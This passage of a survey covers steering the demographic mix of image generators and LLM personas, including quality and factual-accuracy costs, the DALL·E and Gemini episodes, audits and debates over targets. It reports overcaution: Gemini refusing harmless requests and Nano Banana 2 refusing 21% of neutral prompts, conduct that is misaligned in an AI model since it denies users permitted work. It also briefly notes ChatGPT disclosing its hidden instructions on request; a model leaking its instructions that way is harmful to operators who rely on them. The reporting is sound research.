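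*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) selects personas so that their answers to a personality questionnaire resemble a set of human responses. The method first favours personas whose answers are more common among people than in the pool, using a ratio like qᵢ/pᵢ. It then uses optimal transport, which pairs personas with human responses so that the total difference is as small as possible. The ratio step alone came closer to the human responses than raking did, and the pairing step improved the match further. A close match on personality doesn't guarantee the right shares of women or older people.

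Personas with the correct demographics can still give unrealistic answers. When Jang and colleagues put the same survey question to the same persona 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of persona and question. The combined answers of 100 personas had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. Asking GPT-4o once for the population's answers, without any personas, reduced this to 0.22. The single request also did better than personas that matched the real respondents' demographics. For users who need an answer from each persona, shuffling the answer options and rewording the questions between calls cut the distance by 21%.

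## What steering costs in quality, variety and accuracy

Pictures that match their target demographic mix can still be less sharp, fit the prompt less well, look too much alike or be historically inaccurate. Similarly, personas with the right demographics can give unrealistic answers.

Selection returns pictures exactly as the model made them, so its main drawback is the extra calls. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, timed Stable Diffusion at 3.69 seconds per picture on a fast graphics card. At that speed, generating one picture at a time, 100 doctors straight from the 80/20 model take about 6 minutes, and 100 split evenly between men and women take about 15. For surgeons, only 2% of whom come out as women, an even split takes over two and a half hours. Prompting adds very little time. In Nizam and Davis's system, the language model takes 0.3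 to 0.5 seconds for each new prompt.

Selection can still change the average quality of the set. If 3% of a model's pictures of men and 8% of its pictures of women have badly drawn hands, then 4% of the pictures in a set of 80% men and 20% women will have them, compared with 5.5% in an even split.

### Image quality

The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a reference set. A network called Inception turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its content. For each set, FID takes the average of these lists, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. It then computes

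FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score means that the two sets are more alike.

FID compares generated pictures with a reference set, so a change in demographic mix can affect the score. Suppose pictures of men and women differ by 10 units on one feature, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group, and are the same on all others. If 80% of the reference pictures show men, an unsteered set with the same mix scores 0. An even split moves the average by 3 units and the standard deviation from 10.8 to 11.2, so it scores 3² + 0.4² ≈ 9.2. The higher FID counts as a loss of quality, even though every picture in the even set could have come from the original model.

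A fairer comparison would score women against women and men against men, or reweight the reference pictures to match the target mix. Park, Lee and colleagues instead used 14,926 captions of scenes without people, and scored how far each method's pictures differed from the unsteered model's. Their own method, entanglement-free attention (EFA), adds the chosen attribute inside the network and is trained to change only the part of the picture that shows a person. For gender, EFA scored 0.23, while four other methods scored between 1.9 and 15.8. On a larger set that included people, EFA's score rose to 0.32 and the other four fell. The rise may partly reflect the intended change of mix. Neither EFA score measures whether the steered people look worse.

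Gaintseva and colleagues used CMMD, a newer distance based on CLIP's features, which is also sensitive to the demographic mix. On 30,000 everyday captions, EquiSteer left CMMD almost unchanged on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.532 before, 0.519 after). But many such captions describe scenes without people or already say "man" or "woman", and EquiSteer is designed not to act on these. The result shows that the method does little harm to ordinary requests, but it is weaker evidence about the images the method does change, such as those of doctors.

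Other measures depend less on the mix. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), a paper on making generated images more varied, reports precision and recall alongside FID. Precision is the share of generated images that are close to some reference image, and recall is the share of reference images that are close to some generated one. MUSIQ, a model trained on people's aesthetic ratings, scores each image without any reference and can give a high score to a beautiful image of the wrong thing.

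### Agreement with the prompt

CLIPScore measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP turns both into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, usually multiplied by a constant. The constant and the version of CLIP vary between papers, so pictures that score 0.785 in one paper may fit their prompts as well as pictures that score 26.4 in another.

In *FairImagen*, Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025) measured what is lost when the prompt names the attribute. They generated 12 pictures for each of 100 occupations with Stable Diffusion 3, dividing the prompts evenly among the groups. Their balance score runs from 0 for a single group to 1 for equal shares, and the 80/20 split of doctors would score 0.4.

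| Named in the prompt | Gender balance | Race balance | CLIPScore | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| Gender | 0.732 | – | 0.766 | 0.586 |
| Race | – | 0.444 | 0.752 | 0.566 |
| Both | 0.690 | 0.478 | 0.747 | 0.574 |

Visual quality hardly changed, and agreement with the prompt, as measured by CLIP, fell by 2% to 5%. Bias in CLIP may explain some of this drop. CLIP was trained on captions from the web, so it may rate a picture of a man as a closer match for "firefighter" than an equally good picture of a woman. Correctly changing the demographic mix would then lower the score, as it does with FID.

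Comparisons between methods also depend on who runs them. When Gaintseva and colleagues tested Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which edits the model's weights, for gender on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it lowered the CLIP score from 26.4 to 18.1. When Park, Lee and colleagues tested it for gender on similar captions, the score fell only from 26.3 to 25.1. Both teams were comparing UCE with their own method, and the larger drop may come from the settings Gaintseva and colleagues chose for UCE.

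Newer tests use a vision-language model to check whether a picture shows what the prompt describes. A picture can pass and still fill in what the prompt leaves open with a stereotype. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, pictures from OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched neutral prompts 99.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the older Stable Diffusion 3, but they were slightly more stereotyped, scoring 3.49 against 3.22 on a scale of 0 to 5.

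### Clothes, houses and backgrounds

Changing the gender or race of the person in a picture may change other parts of the picture too. Park, Lee and colleagues show that, for the prompt "face of successful man with his house", two earlier methods made the men more racially varied but also changed the material and style of the houses, and gave some groups run-down homes.

The researchers measured such changes by generating each picture twice from the same starting noise, once with steering and once without. They cut out the person and compared the rest of the two pictures using PSNR, a measure of pixel error in decibels. At 20 decibels the typical error is 10% of the brightness range, and at 30 it is about 3%. They also scored the similarity of the whole pictures using features from a network called DINO, with 1 meaning identical.

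These are the gender results for prompts that named an occupation and a place, such as a nurse in a hospital. The imbalance score would be 0.6 for the 80/20 split among doctors and 0 for an even split.

| Method | Imbalance | PSNR | Approximate pixel error | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | 0.56 | 19.3 | 11% | 0.857 |
| UCE | 0.49 | 16.8 | 14% | 0.747 |
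| Interpret Diffusion | 0.31 | 14.0 | 20% | 0.618 |
| Concept Algebra+ | 0.02 | 15.1 | 18% | 0.752 |
| EFA | 0.06 | 29.7 | 3% | 0.941 |

Of these methods, Concept Algebra+ is the closest to prompting that names the attribute, because it steers with the phrases "female person" and "male person". It balanced gender almost perfectly but changed a lot of the background. EFA avoided most of that change, so gender can be balanced without a large side effect. But EFA needs access to the network's internals, and the paper didn't test ordinary prompts that name the attribute.

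PSNR is also stricter than most users need. If steering changes the background behind a nurse from one ordinary corridor to another, the pixel error is large but no one is worse off. The changes do harm when they follow a pattern, such as placing one group in front of poorer houses, and an average pixel error can't reveal that.

*Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) compares how often certain features, mostly clothing, appear in pictures from matching prompts for "a man" and "a woman". Its GEP score is the average size of the differences across features. If ties appeared on 40% of the men and 5% of the women, the difference for ties would be 0.35. This method requires only prompts and outputs, whereas the paired test needs control of the starting noise.

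But the model's unsteered pictures may already show a difference between men and women. To isolate the added word's effect, a user could compare the women in pictures generated from "a doctor" with those generated from "a female doctor". If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second wore white coats, naming the gender would have lowered the share by 20 points. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that they didn't check whether their demographic words changed setting, clothing or expression, so these may have changed as skin tones became more even.

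Some generators fill in these details as text before drawing the image. In an example from Park and colleagues' *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, the built-in language model expanded a neutral prompt about a cab driver, calling the driver "he" and adding a worn leather jacket, khaki trousers and a faded blue shirt. With such a system, one demographic word in the prompt could change the description of the whole scene. A user can reduce this risk by specifying the clothes and setting in every version of the prompt.

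### Variety within a named group

A demographically balanced set can still have almost no variety within each group. If all the men were copies of one man and all the women copies of one woman, half of the pairs in a large, evenly split set would still look different. A similarity score averaged over the whole set can therefore hide the lack of variety within groups, so it is better to compute the score separately for each group.

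Near-copies occur, for example, among HiDream's headshots in the face-recognition audit. The prompts for those headshots all named the group. There is no comparable figure for the same groups under a neutral prompt, so naming the group may not be the cause.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, looked for sameness in pictures of objects. They asked five image models for eight products, such as a car or a laptop, with and without saying that the product was for one of nine groups, such as women or elderly people. They generated 20 pictures per prompt and used GPT-4o to label features such as colour and shape. All 20 of Flux 2 Pro's laptops for women were rose gold. Imagen 4 and Flux 2 Pro drew menstrual cups when asked for a "cup for women".

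The paper reports that all 20 pictures shared a feature in 26.6% of the combinations of model, object and group, but that figure makes the problem look worse than it is. It comes from 852 cases, and there are only 360 such combinations, so the percentage must count each of eight features separately and include the neutral prompts (5 × 8 × 10 × 8 = 3,200). Two of those features, whether text appears on the product and whether it appears in the background, could easily be the same in every picture without any stereotype. The individual examples are better evidence that a demographic word can affect much more than a person's appearance.

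Asking for fewer stereotypes can also reduce variety. Choi and colleagues added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompts for cars and sofas on three models. Differences between groups shrank by 31% on average, and GPT Image-1's cars for men and for women ended up looking nearly the same. Within groups, Flux 2 Pro's pictures became more varied, but those from GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image became more alike. The average change within groups wasn't statistically significant, so lost variety is a risk to check for rather than an established effect.

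High variety isn't always good, because mistakes can raise a variety score. Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of products looked varied, but 56% of them didn't follow the instruction to show one product and no people.

### When the prompt already settles who appears

A picture of "a doctor" can reasonably show a person of any gender, but steering that treats a pope or the signers of the US Declaration of Independence the same way produces false pictures. Errors of this kind led Google to suspend image generation in Gemini in 2024.

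*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss in factual accuracy. Its test has 756 entries, 600 for race and 156 for gender, each pairing a historical event with a type of participant. GPT-4o proposed the entries and labelled who took part, using passages from Wikipedia. Two people who checked a sample found about 93% of the labels correct. The image model then drew the participants, and the classifier FairFace assigned each face to one of seven racial groups.

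These are DALL·E 3's results for race:

| Added to the prompt | Main group | Groups present | Surplus groups per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "from diverse racial groups" | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Anyone can take part, whatever their race | 72.2% | 56.4% | 2.2 |

The first two columns give the share of the seven groups that the picture shows correctly. One scores each group as the main group or not, and the other as present or absent. These scores look better than they are, because a picture with a single, wrong main group gets only two of the seven groups wrong and still scores 71%. A fall from 77% to 72% therefore brings the score close to that of a picture with the wrong main group. The last column converts the paper's diversity measure into the number of racial groups shown beyond those that took part.

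Even without a request for diversity, the pictures had 1.3 surplus groups. Some of these may be FairFace errors, since a single mislabelled face can add a group to a picture. The same classifier labelled all the pictures, so the increase to about 2 is better evidence than the starting level.

The paper's headline figure, a 182% increase in divergence from the true level of diversity, is the average of a 57% increase for race and a 307% increase for gender. The gender increase is so large because the starting value was so low. Surplus genders per picture rose from about 0.1 to 0.4. Stable Diffusion 2.0 lost less accuracy on race than DALL·E 3 did. Its accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points for the groups present.

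Naming a group directly can cause the same errors. Fu and colleagues found that dividing prompts evenly among named groups added women to pictures of "the Pope" and "the King of France".

Selecting from a model's outputs can make a set of pictures less accurate if the user sets the wrong target. Suppose a model mistakenly draws a woman in one of every 100 pictures of a pope. A user who selects for an even split between men and women would discard nearly all the correct pictures and fill half the set with errors.

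### Deciding first whether the attribute is open

A possible remedy is to check each prompt before steering and leave alone any attribute it already fixes. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) built DivBench, a benchmark of 60 short prompts, to test this in *Beyond Overcorrection*. Twenty prompts, such as "farmer", leave gender and race open; 20, such as "pope", fix the gender; and 20, such as "Maasai person", fix the race. They generated 100 pictures per prompt and had a vision-language model label them.

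DivBench defines precision as the share of the groups shown that are allowed, so precision falls when a model draws female popes. It defines recall as the share of the allowed groups that the model shows, so recall falls when every farmer is a man. Neither definition includes how often each group appears, so, taken literally, 99 male chief executives and one woman would score as well as an even split.

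Most of the models had high precision and low recall. Adobe Firefly had the highest recall but more often changed attributes that the prompt had fixed. The study also tested three remedies on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The first steered gender and race at random, whatever the prompt. The other two had the language model Llama 3 complete a sentence about the gender and descent of the person named in the prompt several times, and used the majority answer to decide which attributes to vary. One then steered inside the image model, and the other wrote the attributes into the prompt. Rewriting the prompt gave the best precision and recall, and it requires only black-box access.

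The check is limited by what the language model knows, and the right answer is sometimes debatable. DivBench treats "president of the United States" as male because all presidents so far have been men, but a user might want to picture a future one. It also lists "olympic medal winner" among the prompts with a fixed race, which looks like a mistake.

In Wan and colleagues' remedy, a language model retrieves Wikipedia passages about who took part in the event and adds the information to the image prompt. When the prompt also included the instruction that anyone can take part, this raised DALL·E 3's score for the groups present from 56.4% to 69.5%. The score without any request for diversity was 64.9%. Surplus groups fell from 2.2 to 1.0 per picture. The test favours this method, because the correct answers also came from Wikipedia.

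EquiSteer makes its check inside the image model. At the first step of generation, it measures how strongly the network's activations point towards each attribute, and it doesn't steer if the signal passes a threshold. The threshold is halfway between the average signals for prompts that name the attribute and prompts that don't. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" produced men 73% of the time without this check and 99.5% of the time with it.

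In a further test, a randomly chosen prompt that named the attribute gave a stronger signal than a neutral one at least 98.8% of the time. But the gate might miss prompts that only imply the attribute. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues observed that models handle "firewoman" better than "pope", where the gender is only implied. The gate is also applied once to the whole picture, which is a problem for a prompt like "a male doctor talking to a nurse", where only the doctor's gender is specified.

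These accuracy tests used models up to about DALL·E 3, Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. For 2026 models, *IMPLICIT-Bench* offers only indirect evidence, because its scenes aren't historical. GPT Image 2's strongly stereotyped defaults suggest that it errs towards too little diversity, at least in those scenes. Google's Nano Banana 2 was slightly less stereotyped, but it returned no picture for 21% of the neutral requests, mostly ones involving race, religion or profession. Refusing avoids false pictures, but it also blocks harmless requests.

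## Deployed image generators and the dispute over targets

A hosted image service may adjust the demographic mix before the user tries to. The company can train the model differently, rewrite the prompt before it reaches the model, or generate several pictures and show only some of them. Customers see only the finished pictures, so the source rates they measure describe the whole service.

### What OpenAI changed in DALL·E

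OpenAI announced an early change of this kind in July 2022, saying in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that its pictures of people would now "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The technique worked "at the system level" and applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This suggests that people noticed the change, but the figure doesn't measure the mix itself, and it could reflect a rise from 5% to 60% of users or from 1% to 12%.

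OpenAI didn't say how the technique worked. Users inferred that it added words to their prompts, because requests for a person holding a sign sometimes produced a sign with "black" or "female" written on it, as *New Scientist* reported that month. This is good evidence, since retraining the model wouldn't explain why those words appeared on signs.

OpenAI had also changed the model itself. According to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, filtering unwanted pictures out of the training data had created or amplified demographic biases, and the company corrected for this during training.

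OpenAI confirmed that it rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people in images from an early trial were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT, which turns a user's request into the prompt that DALL·E 3 receives, to describe people more diversely when the request didn't specify their demographics. It also tested a second rewriting step by another language model. On OpenAI's internal score, which is meaningful only for comparing versions, the untuned system got 60.8, the tuned one 64.0, and the best version with a second step 77.1. OpenAI released the tuned version without the second step, which made the service slower and more complex.

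OpenAI also acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, introduce biases of its own, or add people to scenes that had none. An attribute given to one person could also spread to another. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian and left the violinist's race open, the violinist tended to look Asian as well.

In October 2023, the programmer Simon Willison published instructions that ChatGPT had revealed when asked. ChatGPT was to state a gender and a descent for each person and to choose all descents with equal probability. With this method, called a sampling instruction, HiDream produced only 5 of 16 wanted combinations. The six examples of descents in ChatGPT's instructions included both "Caucasian" and "White", so even a perfectly random choice among them would have made a third of the people white.

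### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's Gemini app began generating images of people in early February 2024, and Google suspended the feature about three weeks later. Users had posted images that showed historical figures as the wrong race, and critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

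Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model had also started refusing harmless requests. Raghavan said that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

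"Tuning" could refer to changes to the model's weights, to hidden instructions or to both. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suggested two possible mechanisms to *The Washington Post*. Google might have added ethnic terms to prompts, or it might have generated more pictures than it displayed and selected among them by ranking those with darker-skinned people higher. Raghavan did not confirm either mechanism in his account. Google began to let users generate pictures of people again in August 2024, starting with paying subscribers.

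### What OpenAI measured, and when it stopped publishing

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) has the most detailed demographic figures that the company has published for an image generator. OpenAI tested prompts that left demographics open, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and generated 20 pictures for each. These are the results for pictures of individuals:

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
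|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts whose 20 pictures included both genders | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts whose 20 pictures included more than one race | 52% | 85% |

Most prompts must have produced one gender almost exclusively. Only 46% of the sets of 20 included both genders, whereas about 99% would have if every prompt had produced the average of 79% men.

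OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o was less biased than DALL·E 3 on all its metrics. This is true of the measures of variety, but the share of East Asian people fell. East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people together made up 4% of the individuals, although more than half of the world's population lives in Asia. This is a poor match for the world's population, the standard that OpenAI set for DALL·E 2 in 2022. By 2025 the company no longer claimed to aim for that standard. It said its figures didn't imply a single correct balance, and that it eventually wanted the defaults to suit each user's location.

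OpenAI also tested prompts such as "the founding fathers", where the demographics should not vary. GPT-4o's pictures had the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3.

OpenAI's later cards, the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, report how well the company blocks sexual, violent, hateful and other forbidden pictures, but contain no demographic measurements. OpenAI may still measure the demographic mix internally, but outsiders have to rely on their own counts for the current models.

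### Audits of hosted generators

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable. Each prompt also asked for a photorealistic picture, and each model produced 400 pictures per prompt. The share of men was:

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
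| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

With 400 pictures per prompt, chance can't explain differences this large. Balestri calls the effect of wording on Gemini negligible because women were the majority every time, but it matters a lot to a user who selects among the outputs to get an even split of men and women. That user needs about 3.7 calls per picture with "a human being" and about 100 with "someone".

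The classifier DeepFace labelled 96% of the people as White, and none of Gemini's 1,600 as Black or Asian. These shares are less certain than those for gender. Balestri also measured skin tone separately and found many medium tones in Gemini's pictures, so DeepFace may have labelled some ambiguous faces as White. The skin measurements are also imperfect, partly because the models often gave women warm-toned make-up, which made their skin measure as darker.

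*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) includes a smaller check of OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 pictures for each of five occupations. Men made up 80% of the programmers, 70% of the firefighters, 65% of the cleaners and 35% of the nurses. Each figure has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the order of the occupations is more informative than the exact shares.

Audits of pictures of doctors can compare the results with workforce records. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* did this for critical care in the United States, with these shares of women:

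| | Adult critical care | Paediatric critical care |
|---|---|---|
| Attending physicians | 27.3% | 49.6% |
| Trainees | 34.7% | 65.2% |
| DALL·E 3 | 78.3% | 77.3% |
| Midjourney 6.0 | 9.3% | 20.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 19.7% | 60.3% |

*Seeing Is Believing?* covered AI-generated images of doctors in 30 medical specialties in England. Women made up 14% of the doctors in DeepAI's images and 21% of those in Microsoft Designer's, compared with 53% in National Health Service (NHS) recruitment data. Neither service produced any images of female general practitioners.

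The results for DALL·E 3 are hard to reconcile. OpenAI found mostly women in its early trial and 86% men in its 2025 comparison. *DebiasPI* got almost only men from headlines about career success, and the critical-care audit found 78% women. The prompts differed, and the hidden instructions in use at the time may have differed too. A product's name is therefore not enough to predict its source rates, and an audit can be out of date within months.

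### A changed prompt or a changed model

Suppose a service used to show women in 20% of its pictures of doctors and now shows them in 50%. The company may have retrained the model, or it may have left the model unchanged and added the word "female" to 37.5% of the prompts, which also brings the share to 50% if the added word always produces a woman.

Hidden selection could give the same result. An auditor who counts men and women will find an even split in all three cases and can't distinguish them even with a larger sample, because the distributions are identical.

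Other details in a picture can support a particular explanation, such as words like "female" appearing on a sign or the women starting to wear different clothes. The absence of such details proves little, since a well-designed rewriter leaves no trace in the picture. The direct evidence is the text that reaches the model. OpenAI's programming interface for DALL·E 3 returned the rewritten prompt with each picture. Comparing a chat app with the programming interface can also help, but OpenAI noted that the two had different safeguards, so a difference between their results might have several causes.

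The distinction matters to a user because hidden rewriting can depend on the prompt's wording. OpenAI's 2022 technique applied to prompts that didn't specify race or gender. If naming a gender turned off the whole technique, a user who balanced men and women by specifying gender in the prompts would also have lost the adjustment for race. It is safest to count the results for the exact prompts in use and to name every attribute that matters.

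The same uncertainty affects research. DALL·E 2 had the smallest initial skin-tone error of the four generators that Nizam and Davis tested. This may be because of its training or because OpenAI's system-level technique was still active.

### Five answers to "which mix?"

People who favour equal shares argue that a request for "a doctor" leaves gender open, so neither gender should be more likely. *Fair Diffusion* takes this view. The rule needs no statistics and is easy to apply to gender. For race, the result depends on how many groups are on the list. A quarter of the doctors will be Black if the list has four groups, but only a seventh will be if it has seven.

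Equal shares are harder to defend for the prompt "a person suspected of a crime". With four racial groups, a quarter of the suspects will be Black, about twice the group's share of the US population. The same share that would be generous representation in images of doctors repeats a stereotype in images of suspects.

Others want pictures to match the actual make-up of an occupation or population. They argue that a large set of pictures implies something about the world, and that an accurate mix neither hides inequality nor exaggerates it. But the facts don't determine a single target. The records above would justify making 27%, 35%, 50%, 53% or 65% of pictured doctors women, depending on the country, the specialty and the career stage. *Generative AI in Medicine* found that generated pictures partly matched the current US physician workforce but showed a far lower share of women than is found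 among doctors in training.

Police data are the obvious source for the demographics of crime suspects. In the FBI's figures for 2019, about 27% of the people arrested were Black. Those figures reflect where police patrol and whom they stop as well as who breaks the law. For example, Black and white Americans report similar rates of illegal drug use, but police arrest Black Americans for drug offences at a higher rate. Arrest data are therefore the right source for an article about whom the police arrest but not for one about who commits crimes, and a viewer can't tell from a picture of a suspect which subject it illustrates.

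A third group wants a mix that counters stereotypes. They argue that pictures shape what people expect and which careers they consider, so a careers leaflet might show a larger share of women among surgeons than there is today. This argument doesn't settle how large the share should be, and the target could be the share among trainees or half. For images of suspects, the same reasoning means showing fewer people from groups that viewers already associate with crime, perhaps fewer than their share of the population. An extreme version would make every suspect white, which would also be a distortion.

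Supporters of unadjusted output object to companies adding things that the user didn't request. Hidden changes make a tool less predictable and can go badly wrong, as they did with Gemini, and a user who wants a woman doctor can ask for one. These are reasonable objections to secret rewriting, but they don't make the unadjusted mix neutral. Developers choose and filter the training data and train the model on people's preferences, and OpenAI found that its own filter had added bias.

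The unadjusted mix isn't an accurate picture of society either. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared 1.5 million text personas from four language models with US labour statistics for 41 occupations. The models exaggerated the share of whichever group was typical of an occupation. Nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic, and Black workers were almost absent from many occupations. Unadjusted output can show women as 9% of doctors. It can also give suspects darker skin than people in most other roles, as Nizam and Davis found with Realistic Vision.

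The remaining option is to let the user choose the target. Nizam and Davis argue that people can reasonably disagree about the right target, so a tool should state which one it used and how closely the pictures matched it. Letting the user choose suits someone illustrating a leaflet or building a test set, who knows what the pictures are for. The tool still needs a default, because many people will type "a doctor" and accept whatever appears.

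*Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, an audit of images of eye doctors, similarly concludes that no single target fits every context, so the benchmark should match the purpose. Images meant to show the profession as it is should reflect the real workforce, while a more equitable mix is appropriate where that is the goal. This advice settles most cases for doctors but helps less with suspects, because every available mix can mislead someone. A user may do better with a picture of a suspect that shows no face.

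### What people want from the pictures

Studies of users are mostly small. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that shows the gender, race and age mix of a set of Stable Diffusion pictures and lets the user change it. The researchers asked 18 people with varied jobs and backgrounds to think aloud as they used it. They concluded that the tool helped participants express their differing views of who should appear, and made a hidden default a conscious choice. The study is good evidence that people can make this choice when a tool presents it, but 18 people are too few to show which targets the public would choose. The tool also edits pictures during sampling, so it requires more than black-box access. Varif.ai later offered similar controls through prompts.

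In *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), people ranked Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" by how well each matched their expectations. The pictures they ranked highest were among the least typical of the model's output. One of the most typical pictures appeared in 74 rankings, and in 55 of them people placed it in the seventh or eighth row, far from what they expected. A model's most common output can therefore differ greatly from what its users expect.

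Expectations can be stereotyped too. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, interviewed 17 people about pictures from DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stability AI. Participants first described what they expected from prompts such as "a manager", then compared pictures from the original prompts with pictures from versions that GPT-4o had rewritten to avoid stereotypes. They said they valued diversity but often found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they had imagined. One expected a Bangladeshi person to have dark skin and a beard, yet was disappointed that the pictures of "a beautiful person" included no men. Another at first accepted the usual pictures of beauty but preferred the more varied set after seeing it.

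The rewritten prompts had drawbacks that participants could see. They often turned one person into a group and replaced local details with generic offices and city streets. They also left some demographic defaults unchanged. All the dietitians were still women, and "a musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar. So a preference for the original pictures may reflect the lost detail rather than the change in who appears.

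*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, because raters judged diversity, fit to the prompt and overall preference separately. The study collected 1,971 judgments comparing its method, which steers inside the model, with five others. Raters found its pictures more diverse 88% to 90% of the time, but against four of the five alternatives they were about evenly divided on which pictures they preferred overall.

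### Whether the mix changes beliefs

The case for countering stereotypes depends on pictures affecting viewers. The most direct evidence comes from image search. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked people to estimate the share of women in an occupation before and after seeing search results with an altered gender mix. On average, the results accounted for about 7% of the later estimate. If that estimate is a weighted average, someone who thinks 30% of doctors are women and then sees results that are half women would raise their estimate to 31.4%. One set of pictures therefore has little effect. Repeated exposure could have a larger one, but the experiment didn't measure that.

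A newer experiment shows that generated faces can affect how people judge real ones, although it concerns attractiveness, not the demographic mix. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) had 570 US adults evaluate job candidates. Some first saw candidates with AI-generated faces that other people had rated as highly attractive. Compared with participants who hadn't seen such faces, they then rated a set of real candidates as less hireable and trustworthy, and advanced fewer of them to an interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The researchers picked the generated faces for their attractiveness, so ordinary output might have a weaker effect.

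The same study shows that a set of images with equal numbers from each group can still present some groups more favourably than others. It audited 27 generators with prompts that named one of 14 racial, ethnic or national groups. In every generator, faces from prompts for White people scored higher on both of the study's main automated measures of attractiveness than faces from prompts for Black or Nigerian people. The gap between White and Black faces was about twice as large as in real photographs, so it probably isn't just a bias in the measures.

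### Rules that bear on the mix

The most specific U.S. rule covers federal purchases. President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. Its opening section criticizes an AI model, evidently Gemini, for changing the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. The order directs agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and truthful when users seek facts. Neutrality means that developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

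A target that the user sets fits within that exception, because the user requests the mix. Hidden prompt rewriting is more likely to fall outside it, particularly if it makes historical pictures inaccurate. But the order defines a language model as one that generates natural-language responses, so it is doubtful that the order covers standalone image generators, even though its opening example involves images. The order also does not cover products for the general public, although a company that sells the same model to the government and the public may prefer not to maintain two versions.

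In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The office told agencies to write the two principles into contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as system cards and acceptable-use policies, and a way for users to report problems. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The guidance doesn't set a demographic target. A vendor can largely comply by disclosing how its system works, and those disclosures would also help outside auditors if they became public.

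Advertising rules apply to the person who publishes a picture, whatever tool made it. Since 2019, the UK advertising code has banned gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence. The rule covers how an advert portrays people, so a set of images with equal numbers of men and women could still break it.

### Setting a group's share to zero

A tool that can produce any mix can also leave a group out. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent biased targets. Excluding a group often takes fewer calls than balancing the set. With the 80/20 model, an even set of doctors takes about 2.5 calls per picture, while an all-male set takes 1.25.

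Whether exclusion is misuse depends on the purpose. A historian illustrating an all-male medical school of the 1850s has good reason to leave women out. A landlord who shows only white tenants in adverts may be violating the US Fair Housing Act, which bans housing adverts that indicate a racial preference. In *Ragin v. New York Times Co.* (1991), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over adverts whose models were almost all white. The same reasoning would presumably apply to adverts that show generated people.

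Leaving a group out of synthetic test data can hide a fault. If a system fails on 2% of men and 10% of women, a vendor who tests it only on pictures of men can report a failure rate of 2%. A buyer who knows only that the test used 10,000 generated faces cannot tell that women were left out.

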